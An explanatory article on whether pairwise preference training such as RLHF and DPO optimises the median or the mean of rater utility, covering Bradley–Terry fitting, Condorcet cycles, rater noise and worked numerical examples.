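# Median and average value in policies trained on pairwise preferences

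## What pairwise preference training is and why the question arises

Pairwise preference training tunes a language model using human judgements that one response is better than another. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model until it produces the kind of response that raters tend to pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is most useful for tasks such as writing poems or giving advice, which lack the tests of correctness that sums and programs often have. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert describes preferences as what developers fall back on when there is no right answer.

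A choice between two responses shows which one the rater liked better, but not by how much. Training on such choices may therefore favour a response that most raters slightly prefer, even if the alternative does more good on average. People often reduce this worry to the slogan that preference training optimises the median, not the mean.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the clip with the better behaviour. They could also call a tie or decline to compare. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and another learned to act in ways the first predicted raters would prefer. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned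 to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to specify in a formula.

Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model, on the wide mix of requests that customers sent to it. The work had three stages:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, and its product serves as the *reference model* for what follows.
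2. The contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. A reward model is a function that gives each response a single score.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm tuned the language model to produce responses with high scores, using about 31,000 further prompts.

The system being trained is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy in this sense.

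The second stage needs a bridge from choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the *logistic loss*, summed over all comparisons:

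loss = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so the loss is largest when the rejected response scores far above the chosen one.

In the third stage the policy has two aims that pull against each other, a high score and closeness to the reference model. Training maximises

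average of r(response) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and λ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the price is there: the reward model is accurate only near the responses that raters actually compared, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

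"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" introduced a shortcut, DPO, that tunes the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises the objective above has an exact formula, which can be inverted to express a response's score in terms of the ratio between the tuned policy's probability for it and the reference model's. DPO puts that ratio in place of the score in the logistic loss. Both methods fit the Bradley–Terry model to the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so both lack any information the pairs leave out.

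### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Raters could instead score each response out of ten, which would show how much better they thought one response was than another. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) still gives much the same reason. In Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano describes the difficulty of scoring from the rater's point of view and accepts losing information about the strength of preferences.

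The 2017 experiments only partly support the choice of comparisons over scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on scores, but on the Atari games neither was consistently better. A computer with access to the true reward generated both kinds of feedback, so the results show how easily a network learns from each kind but not how well people provide it.

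Better evidence about people comes from an older paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 participants in each. Some participants gave numbers and others picked the larger of two items. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. When people judged the areas of circles, 6% of the direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 18% of the converted ones. For distances between cities, the figures were 17% and 46%. Comparing was also faster in every task. In one, a typical participant took 144 seconds to compare paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes and 525 seconds to count the mistakes in each.

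Two of the seven tasks, judging advertising taglines and judging how relevant an image is to a search, had no true answer and seem most similar to rating chatbot responses. The advantage shrank in these tasks, with error rates of 29% against 31% and 22% against 27%. Error here meant disagreement between participants, which is a misleading measure if people differ in taste rather than all estimating the same quantity. Shah and colleagues also point out that each comparison yields a single bit, so comparing is the better method only when its noise is low enough to compensate.

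A rater comparing two responses can still say that one is *much* better, so the case against absolute scores is not a reason to discard the size of a preference. Some interfaces let raters record it. Lambert gives the example of an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early Claude models, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But he adds that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry model, so the size is lost even when raters have recorded it.

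### A response that wins the vote and lowers the average

Studying the effect of the missing sizes requires a number for how good a response is for a particular person, called its *utility*. The *average utility* of a response is the mean of its utilities across all raters. A rater's *utility difference* between responses A and B is the utility of A for that rater minus the utility of B. The *median* utility difference is the middle value when all the raters' differences are put in order. The *win rate* of A over B is the probability that a rater chooses A. The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that a rater chooses the first policy's response when one response is drawn from each.

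Suppose now that 100 raters compare A with B. For 70 of them A is better by 1 unit, and for the other 30 it is worse by 4 units. A might be a recipe without its allergy warning, a little tidier for most readers and a good deal worse for those who needed the warning. Each rater reliably picks the response with the higher utility. A wins by 70 votes to 30. The median utility difference is +1, since the 50th and 51st raters in order both gain 1 unit. The mean is

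(70 × 1 − 30 × 4) / 100 = −0.5

so replacing B with A lowers average utility by half a unit.

If a reward model scores A higher than B by s, its loss on these votes is 70 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + 30 · log(1 + e^s). The loss is smallest where σ(s) = 0.7, which gives s = log(70/30), or about 0.85. Suppose the reference model produced A and B equally often, so that its average utility was 0.25 below that of a policy that always answers B. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/λ), which optimizes the training objective but lowers average utility further. With λ at 1, A appears 70% of the time and the shortfall grows to 0.35. With λ at 0.1, A appears more than 99.9% of the time and the shortfall is practically the full 0.5.

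The votes could not have warned anyone. Other populations produce the same 70–30 split, and so the same lead of 0.85:

| Effect of A instead of B | Votes for A | Median utility difference | Mean utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 gain 1, 30 lose 4 | 70% | +1 | −0.5 |
| 70 gain 1, 30 lose 1 | 70% | +1 | +0.4 |
| 70 gain 4, 30 lose 1 | 70% | +4 | +2.5 |

If each member of the majority gains 1 unit, average value falls when each member of the minority loses more than 7/3 units. The preference data don't show whether the minority's losses exceed that threshold. The calculation also assumes that a unit means the same for every rater, which comparisons can't confirm either.

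The Bradley–Terry model is usually applied on the assumption that all raters share one underlying score for each response and sometimes choose against it by chance. Under that assumption, a 70–30 split means that everybody mildly prefers A and the 30 dissenting votes are noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to this kind of training, describes the assumption as treating raters as interchangeable. When raters really disagree, fitting the reward model settles their disagreement as well as estimating a score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled, labelled and fitted them, and that there is no neutral "human preference" for it to recover. According to *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and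 Farias, 2025), when raters differ, the standard fit is a statistically *inconsistent* estimate of average utility, meaning that it may not approach the true value however many comparisons one collects.

Often the data don't even record how raters split on each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems deliberately keep only the majority's choice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most datasets of its time either had a single rater for each pair or published only the combined label. In a dataset of majority labels, a 70 to 30 split looks the same as a split of 51 to 49 or 100 to 0.

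Win rates also don't measure how much better one output is than another when researchers use them to judge a finished model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred the tuned model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. In principle, average utility could still have fallen if the losses in the remaining 15% were on average more than 5.7 times as large as the gains. The win rate alone can't rule this out, but nothing suggests that it happened. When measured separately on tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, the tuned models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

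### Two kinds of variation behind the slogan

The slogan looks right in the 70–30 example, since training moved towards the response with the positive median difference and away from the one with the higher mean. But the example is very simple: there are only two responses, and each rater always prefers the same one.

It concerns variation *between raters*, where one response is good for some people and bad for others. The slogan can also refer to variation *between the outcomes of one policy*, which requires only one rater. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units, while model B is better by 0.2 units on each of the other two, for spelling and style. B wins two of the three prompts and the median difference favours it by 0.2, but the mean difference favours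 A by about 33. Whitfill and Slocum assume that all the values are the developer's, so the comparison doesn't involve weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

Outcomes can also vary on a single prompt, because a policy draws its responses at random and their consequences may depend on chance. A policy that earns 1,000 units once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10, but it loses 99 comparisons in 100 against a policy that always earns 5. *Alternatiiv keskväärtuse maksimeerimisele*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, proves that for any margin and any probability below 1, there is a problem in which the policy with the highest mean does worse than some other policy by more than that margin with more than that probability. The thesis treats this as a drawback of the mean and develops a smoothed version of the median to replace it.

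Ordinary preference data mix variation between people with variation between prompts. If each pair has one rater and the prompts differ, a 70% win rate may come from a minority of people who get a worse response on every prompt, or from a minority of prompts on which everyone gets a worse response.

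## Three meanings of "the median"

The word "median" in the slogan is ambiguous too. It could refer to the median of the raters' utility differences, to the response whose utilities have the highest median, or to the response that suits the rater in the middle of a range of opinion. These meanings can lead to three different responses, and only the median utility difference always agrees with the majority vote. The examples below use one fixed prompt, utilities vary only between raters, and each rater reliably picks the response with the higher utility.

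### The median utility difference

When the raters' utility differences between A and B stand in order, the sign of the middle one matches the majority preference, as long as no rater is indifferent and the vote isn't evenly split. The proof takes two lines:

- If a majority prefers A, more than half of the differences are above zero, so the middle one is above zero.
- If a majority prefers B, more than half of the differences are below zero, so the middle one is below zero.

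These are the only two possibilities, so the reasoning also runs backwards: a positive median means that a majority prefers A.

The result needs both conditions. Suppose 40 raters prefer A, 25 prefer B and 35 find the two equally good. The median difference is zero, although A wins by 40 to 25 among the raters with a preference. If the interface forces the other 35 to choose and they choose at random, A gets 57.5% of the votes on average. Or suppose two raters each gain 1 unit from A and two each lose 4. The vote is a tie, but the median is −1.5 under the usual convention of averaging the middle two values when the number of values is even.

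The vote determines only the sign of the median difference. Multiplying each rater's utilities by a different positive factor wouldn't change any votes. So the sign of the median difference, unlike the sign of the mean difference, doesn't depend on whether a unit of utility means the same for different people.

### The response with the highest median utility

A reader might instead take the slogan to mean that each response has its own median utility across raters, and that training picks the response for which this is highest. That sounds like almost the same thing, but three raters are enough to separate the two:

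| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A minus B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |

A has the higher median utility, 5 against 4, but raters 1 and 3 both prefer B, so A loses the vote by two to one. The bottom row shows how this can happen. The mean of the differences always equals the difference between the means, which is −0.33 here. The same doesn't hold for medians, and in this example the median of the differences is −1 while the difference between the medians is +1. The mean also favours B here, so A wins only on median utility.

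The option with the higher median can lose the vote almost unanimously. This happens if, among 101 raters, 50 value A at 0 and B at 1, another 50 value A at 6 and B at 7, and the last values A at 5 and B at 4. The medians are again 5 for A and 4 for B, but B wins by 100 votes to 1.

Even a better training method could not find the highest median from comparisons alone, because the same votes can occur whichever response has the higher median. If we add 10 to both of rater 1's utilities in the three-rater example, all three raters choose as before and the mean difference is still −0.33. But the median utility is now 6 for A and 7 for B, so B has the higher median.

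Some voting rules do use the highest median, but they require voters to grade the options, not just compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes one, median grading, in which people grade every option on a scale such as "excellent" to "terrible" and the option with the best median grade comes first. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed a refined version, majority judgment, and insist that voters share a common language of grades. If people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings do. The same problem could arise when raters score responses out of ten, since two raters who think equally well of a response may give it a 6 and an 8.

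### The favourite of the median rater

When raters disagree about how much of something they want, such as length, formality or caution, it makes sense to order the raters themselves by the amount they want and look for the one in the middle.

Suppose three raters want answers of 50, 100 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from the length they want. The median rater wants 100 words, and a 100-word answer wins a majority vote against an answer of any other length. The raters who want 50 and 100 words prefer it to anything longer, and the raters who want 100 and 400 words prefer it to anything shorter.

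This is an instance of the *median voter theorem*, which Duncan Black published in 1948. It applies when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it and likes options less as they move away from that point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking with the median voter's favourite at the top. With an even number, there may be ties. For example, if only the raters who want 50 and 400 words vote, any two lengths between those limits get one vote each.

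The favourite of the median rater needn't have the highest average utility. That depends on how quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance:

| Length of answer | Distance from what each rater wants | Median distance | Mean distance | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 25, 25, 325 | 25 | 125 | 35,625 |
| 100 words | 50, 0, 300 | 50 | 117 | 30,833 |
| 183 words | 133, 83, 217 | 133 | 144 | 23,889 |

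If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the best length on average is the mean of the three wishes, 550/3 or about 183 words. If it grows with the distance itself, the best length on average is 100 words. Adding a word to a 100-word answer, or cutting one, moves it one word further from two raters and one word closer to the third, so the total distance rises by one. In that case the median rater's favourite is also the response with the highest average utility, and the slogan's contrast between median and mean disappears. A rule between these two, such as distance to the power 1.5, puts the best length at about 142 words.

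The three raters vote the same way under all of these rules, because a shorter distance is always better. So a developer who sees 100 words win still can't tell whether it is the best length on average or roughly half the best length. The votes also don't show how far away the third rater is. If that rater wanted 4,000 words instead of 400, 100 words would still win every vote, but the best length under squared distance would rise to about 1,383.

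In the same example, the median rater's favourite differs from the response with the highest median utility. A 75-word answer is 25 words away from what two of the three raters want, so its median distance is 25. That is the lowest possible, so 75 words has the highest median utility, but it loses to 100 words by two votes to one. The "right" length for these three people is 75 words if we maximise median utility, 100 if we choose the median rater's favourite, and 183 if we take the mean of their preferred lengths.

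Black's theorem requires options that lie on a single line, but real responses usually differ in several ways at once, such as length, friendliness and accuracy. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that the median result doesn't extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one dimension. They offer a result about the mean instead. Under certain conditions, if a 64% majority is required to defeat the mean voter's favourite outcome, no alternative can do so. That outcome may lose ordinary majority votes, but not by a wide margin. The three raters above don't meet the conditions, since 100 words beats 183 words with 67% of the vote. Still, the theorem is a reason not to assume that voting always pulls towards a median and away from a mean.

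### When no response wins

In voting theory, an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote is the *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in the eighteenth century. The 100-word answer is one. There can't be two, because each would have to beat the other. But there may be none at all:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
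| Utility of A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every response loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. Halpern and colleagues note that such a cycle can arise even when, as here, every individual has a consistent ranking.

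The median utility difference is +1 for A over B, +1 for B over C and +1 for C over A. Suppose a developer's model answers with C. Replacing C with B, then B with A, then A with C brings a median gain of 1 unit each time, yet the model ends up answering with C again. This can't happen with the mean, because the mean differences around such a cycle always sum to zero. Here they are 0, +2.67 and −2.67.

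In a case like this, "training optimises the median" doesn't describe any outcome, because no response has a positive median utility difference against both of the others. Choosing the response with the highest median utility doesn't help either, since all three have a median utility of 1.

Reward models have the same problem, because they give each response a number and no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, without ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. In the example above, the votes are symmetrical, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three responses the same score. Tuning then leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model,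 and A gets no advantage from its higher average. Some newer methods aim for a random mixture of the cycling responses instead of a single best one.

A cycle doesn't always rule out a best response, though. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second with 51% of the vote, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. The fourth beats the other three with 53%, 52% and 51%, which makes it a Condorcet winner. "The response that majorities favour" therefore still refers to the fourth response, even though no full ranking can agree with every majority.

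How often cycles occur is much less clear. For three responses there are six possible rankings, and when Liu and colleagues drew the shares of raters holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters each rank the responses in a random order, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters and nearly in proportion to 1/n for a large panel. Both results still hold when some responses are more popular than others, provided their popularity weights stay within fixed limits.

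The cycles in the theorem come from a panel of fixed size ranking more and more responses, many of them almost equally popular. This is a reasonable description of a small team of contractors, but it doesn't show that the preferences of a whole population are usually cyclic. In the model with unequal popularity, a rater ranks one response above another with probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. With enough raters, the majority would therefore favour the more popular response in every pair, and there would be no cycles unless some weights were equal. Recorded cycles in real elections appear to be rare.

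*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) makes a more optimistic argument. In practice, each comparison usually has at most one rater, and a reward model trained on such data can give the highest score to the Condorcet winner if one exists. The paper offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works well. But with one vote per pair, the Condorcet winner *in the data* is the response that won all of its recorded comparisons, which may not be the one that a majority of people would choose. If 70% of raters prefer a response to each of ten alternatives, and a different randomly chosen rater judges each pair, the probability that it wins all ten comparisons is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

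### The claim to test

Cycles need at least three responses, so the slogan is on safest ground when it concerns a single pair. There, as in the 70–30 example, a share p of the votes gives A a lead of log(p / (1 − p)) in the reward model, and tuning raises the odds of A when p is above one half. When raters choose reliably and there are no ties, that happens exactly when the median utility difference is positive. This gives a version of the slogan precise enough to be wrong:

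**Pairwise training follows the sign of the median utility difference: it raises the odds of A relative to B when that median is above zero, and lowers them when it is below zero.**

Distinguishing this from the rival claim that training follows the mean requires a group of raters whose median and mean differences have opposite signs. Many populations don't meet this condition. Aouad and colleagues prove that if raters' deviations from the average utility are symmetric, so that any deviation is as likely as its exact opposite, then A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when its average utility is higher. A test therefore needs asymmetric disagreement, such as many small gains against a few large losses, to show whether the trained policy follows the median or the mean.

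## How noise in raters' choices moves the result between median and mean

The claim that pairwise training follows the sign of the median utility difference assumes that raters always pick the response with the higher utility. Real raters sometimes pick the other one because they hesitate, misread or change their minds. If they do this more often when the utility difference is small for them, their votes carry some information about the size of that difference, and the result of training can move from the median towards the mean.

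### From one rater's choice to the win rate

Let d be a rater's utility difference between A and B. The usual model of an unreliable rater applies the Bradley–Terry formula to that one person instead of to the whole pool:

P(the rater chooses A) = σ(βd)

β is the *choice sharpness*. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at very high β the rater almost always chooses the option with higher utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models each rater this way. With β = 1, a rater who gains 1 unit of utility from A chooses it 73% of the time, and a rater who gains 4 units chooses it 98% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the product βd, where d is the gain in utility, so a value of β can be interpreted only once the unit of utility is fixed.

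The win rate of A over B is the average of these probabilities:

win rate = average over raters of σ(βd)

As before, training raises the odds of A exactly when the win rate is above one half.

Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. At t = 1 the line gives 0.75 and the function 0.73. If βd is small for every rater, averaging the line gives

win rate ≈ 1/2 + (β/4) × mean utility difference

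so A wins more than half of the comparisons when its average utility is higher, and the median has no effect. The approximation breaks down first for the raters with the most at stake. At t = 4 the line gives an impossible 1.5, while the function gives 0.98. So β only counts as small if its product with the largest utility differences is small too.

When β is large, the curve is close to a step. Raters almost always choose the option they prefer, so the win rate approaches the share of raters who prefer A, and the size of each rater's gain or loss has almost no effect on it.

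### The 70–30 example with hesitant raters

Take again the population in which 70 raters gain 1 unit from A and 30 lose 4, so that the median difference is +1 and the mean is −0.5. The following figures come from putting this invented population into the formula, not from any published experiment:

- At β = 0.1 the majority choose A 52.5% of the time and the minority 40.1%. The win rate is 0.7 × 0.525 + 0.3 × 0.401 = 0.488.
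- At β = 0.5 the two probabilities are 62.2% and 11.9%, and the win rate is 0.7 × 0.622 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.471.
- At β = 1 they are 73.1% and 1.8%, and the win rate is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

A loses at the two lower values of β and wins at the highest. The result reverses near β = 0.85, where the majority choose A 70% of the time and the minority choose B 97% of the time.

The claim about the sign of the median is therefore false when raters' choices are noisy enough. If the median rater prefers A, the reference model produces A and B equally often, and the penalty λ for moving away from it is 0.1, training at β = 0.5 reduces the share of A to 24%, while training at β = 1 raises it to 67%.

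As β increases, the win rate falls from 50% to a low of about 47% near β = 0.4, then climbs towards 70%. At first, raising β mainly makes the minority's choices more consistent, because the difference in value between the options is larger for them. Once they choose B nearly every time, raising β further only makes the majority's choices more consistent.

Aouad and colleagues analyse a more general population at β = 1, in which some raters gain 1 unit and the rest lose M units. If more than about 68.4% of raters gain, A wins however large M is. Even if the 30 raters in the example each lost 4 million units, A would still get 51.2% of the votes, because the most a rater can do against A is choose B every time. The loss of average utility therefore has no upper limit in this example. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues note in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the ratio between the best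 possible average utility and the average utility achieved by training can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with β.

Low sharpness brings the result closer to the mean but makes each vote less informative. At β = 0.1 the win rate is only 1.2 percentage points below one half, and that gap equals two standard errors only after about 6,800 comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the number of votes needed to learn which of two responses is better grows at least in proportion to 1/β² as β falls.

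### The smoothed median

Between the two extremes, the vote follows a quantity that is neither the mean nor the median. To find it, subtract the same number m from every rater's utility difference and adjust m until the vote is tied:

average over raters of σ(β(d − m)) = 1/2

The left side falls steadily from 1 to 0 as m rises, so exactly one m solves the equation. At m = 0 the left side is A's actual win rate, so A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when the solution is positive. We call this solution the *smoothed median* of the utility differences.

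Statisticians call a value of this type an *M-estimate of location*, a central point at which the pulls of all the observations cancel out. For the mean, each observation pulls in proportion to its distance from the centre, while for the median, every observation pulls equally toward its own side. Here a rater's pull is σ(β(d − m)) − 1/2, which grows almost in proportion to distance at first and then levels off at one half.

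A rater who chooses A with probability σ(βd) behaves like someone who adds a random error to the utility difference d and picks A if the total is positive. The error has a logistic distribution with spread proportional to 1/β. The smoothed median is the ordinary median of these totals over all raters and all the errors they might make. So under this model the slogan is correct about the utility differences with the noise included, but it can be wrong about the utility differences themselves.

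In the 70–30 example the smoothed median moves from the mean to the median as the choices become sharper:

| β | Win rate of A | Smoothed median |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | close to 50% | −0.50, the mean |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | −0.49 |
| 0.5 | 47.1% | −0.29 |
| 0.85 | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 51.7% | +0.12 |
| 2 | 61.7% | +0.54 |
| 5 | 69.5% | +0.82 |
| very large | 70% | +1, the median |

### Decided raters count for less

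A real reward model uses features that responses share to generalize from one pair to another. Aouad and colleagues study this with a simple model. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a rater's utility for the response is a weighted sum of them. The rater's list of weights, θ, is called the *utility vector*. A rater who cares strongly about accuracy has a large weight on accuracy.

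For each comparison, let X be the list of differences between the features of the two responses. The rater chooses the first response with probability p = σ(X·θ), where X·θ is the weighted sum of the differences. Standard training looks for one utility vector, θ̂, that fits everyone's choices. Proposition 1 of the paper describes what it finds if X has a Gaussian distribution centred on zero:

θ̂ is proportional to the average over raters of w(θ) × θ, where w(θ) = average over pairs of p(1 − p)

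The variance of a single choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for a rater who is 90% sure and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure. So the fit recovers a weighted mean of the raters' utility vectors, in which the most predictable raters have the lowest weights.

The proof compares two averages. At the best fit, the model's predicted choices must match the real ones when both are weighted by X:

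average of σ(X·θ̂)X = average of σ(X·θ)X

By Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, the average of g(X)X equals the covariance matrix of X times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(X·θ) is p(1 − p)θ. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling the covariance matrix leaves a positive number times θ̂ on the left and the weighted mean on the right.

In a plain-language summary of the 2026 version of the paper, Aouad and colleagues say that the standard approach can give too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones. In the original version, they go further and say that in the limit the fit ignores the raters who care most. That claim is too strong for Gaussian data. The weight w(θ) shrinks towards zero as θ gets longer, but only in inverse proportion to its length, so the product w(θ) × θ levels off instead of vanishing. With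 independent features of variance 1, a rater contributes a vector of length 0.21 if their utility vector has length 1, 0.39 if it has length 10, and 0.40 if it has length 100. Caring a hundred times as much therefore increases a rater's influence, but less than doubles it.

The distortion can still be large. Suppose half the raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 10, and the other half care only about brevity, with a weight of 1. The average weight on accuracy is ten times the average weight on brevity, but in the fitted model the ratio is only 1.9.

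The limits are the same as for a single pair. If all the utility vectors are short, every weight is close to 1/4 and θ̂ points in the direction of the true mean. If all are long, each rater contributes a vector of about the same length in the direction of their own preferences, which amounts to one vote per person.

### Whether hesitation shows how much is at stake

Noise moves the result towards the mean only if raters make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose instead that all 100 raters pick the response that is worse for them 30% of the time, whatever the size of the difference. A gets 70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58 votes. At β = 0.85, where the vote was tied, the majority also made mistakes 30% of the time, but the minority made them less often. Here both groups have the same error rate, so the minority's larger losses have no effect. Any fixed error rate below one half shrinks the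 majority's lead without reversing it, so A wins exactly when a majority prefers it.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is consistent with this. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, then trained reward models on the altered data. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy at predicting which response raters preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The preferred response's average lead in reward fell much more, halving once about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Errors that depended on the pair were more harmful. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads did far more damage than swapping 30% at random.

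So a good deal depends on whether people really do choose more reliably when they care more.

**Raters can be certain even when little is at stake.** Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice. Because the choice rates are the same, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two errors as equally serious.

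Whitfill and Slocum also asked five raters how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained only on choices. This suggests that choices are a poor guide to strength of preference, although the first model was trained on the quantity it had to predict, and some of the gap may reflect a difference of scale. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts should follow a logistic distribution if the Bradley–Terry model is right, and they found that the amounts don't. This is weaker evidence, because Bradley–Terry specifies the noise in choices about each pair, not how utility differences vary between pairs.

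**Raters can hesitate over something important.** Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may split the votes almost evenly because most people don't spot the error. In Xing's model, β measures how much attention a comparison gets and can vary from pair to pair. The win rate depends only on the product of β and the utility difference. A difference of 4 at β = 0.1 and a difference of 0.4 at β = 1 both produce a 60% win rate, and more votes of the same kind can't distinguish them.

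Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters prefer the better option in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2 units, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A beats both B and C with about 60% of the vote, while B beats C with 88% because that difference is easy to see. A reward model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons gives B the highest score.

Sharpness also varies between people. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The sharpest participant's β was six times the lowest. When the bars differed by one step, the formula puts their chances of choosing correctly at 94% and 61%. Judging angles isn't the same as judging answers, and the figures combine attention with effort and eyesight. (Response times in this experiment did contain some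 information about the size of the difference.)

Differences in sharpness between raters could change which response wins a vote. If rater i has sharpness βᵢ and utility difference dᵢ, then at low sharpness the vote follows the average of βᵢ × dᵢ rather than the average of dᵢ. In the 70–30 example, A would win despite its lower average utility if the minority's sharpness were less than 58% of the majority's.

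Votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two language models, hint at the problem. Xing examined 15,001 of these votes and found that no single set of scores could fully explain the win rates among 32 models (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and ordinary disagreement between voters or differences between prompts could also produce it.

**Raters may have no settled view.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot.

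Random answers about greetings don't threaten the premise much, because little is at stake and the Bradley–Terry model also predicts something close to a coin flip. The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying because people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

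These errors didn't cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, inconsistent raters can pull the result in one direction, which neither a mean nor a median of utilities would explain.

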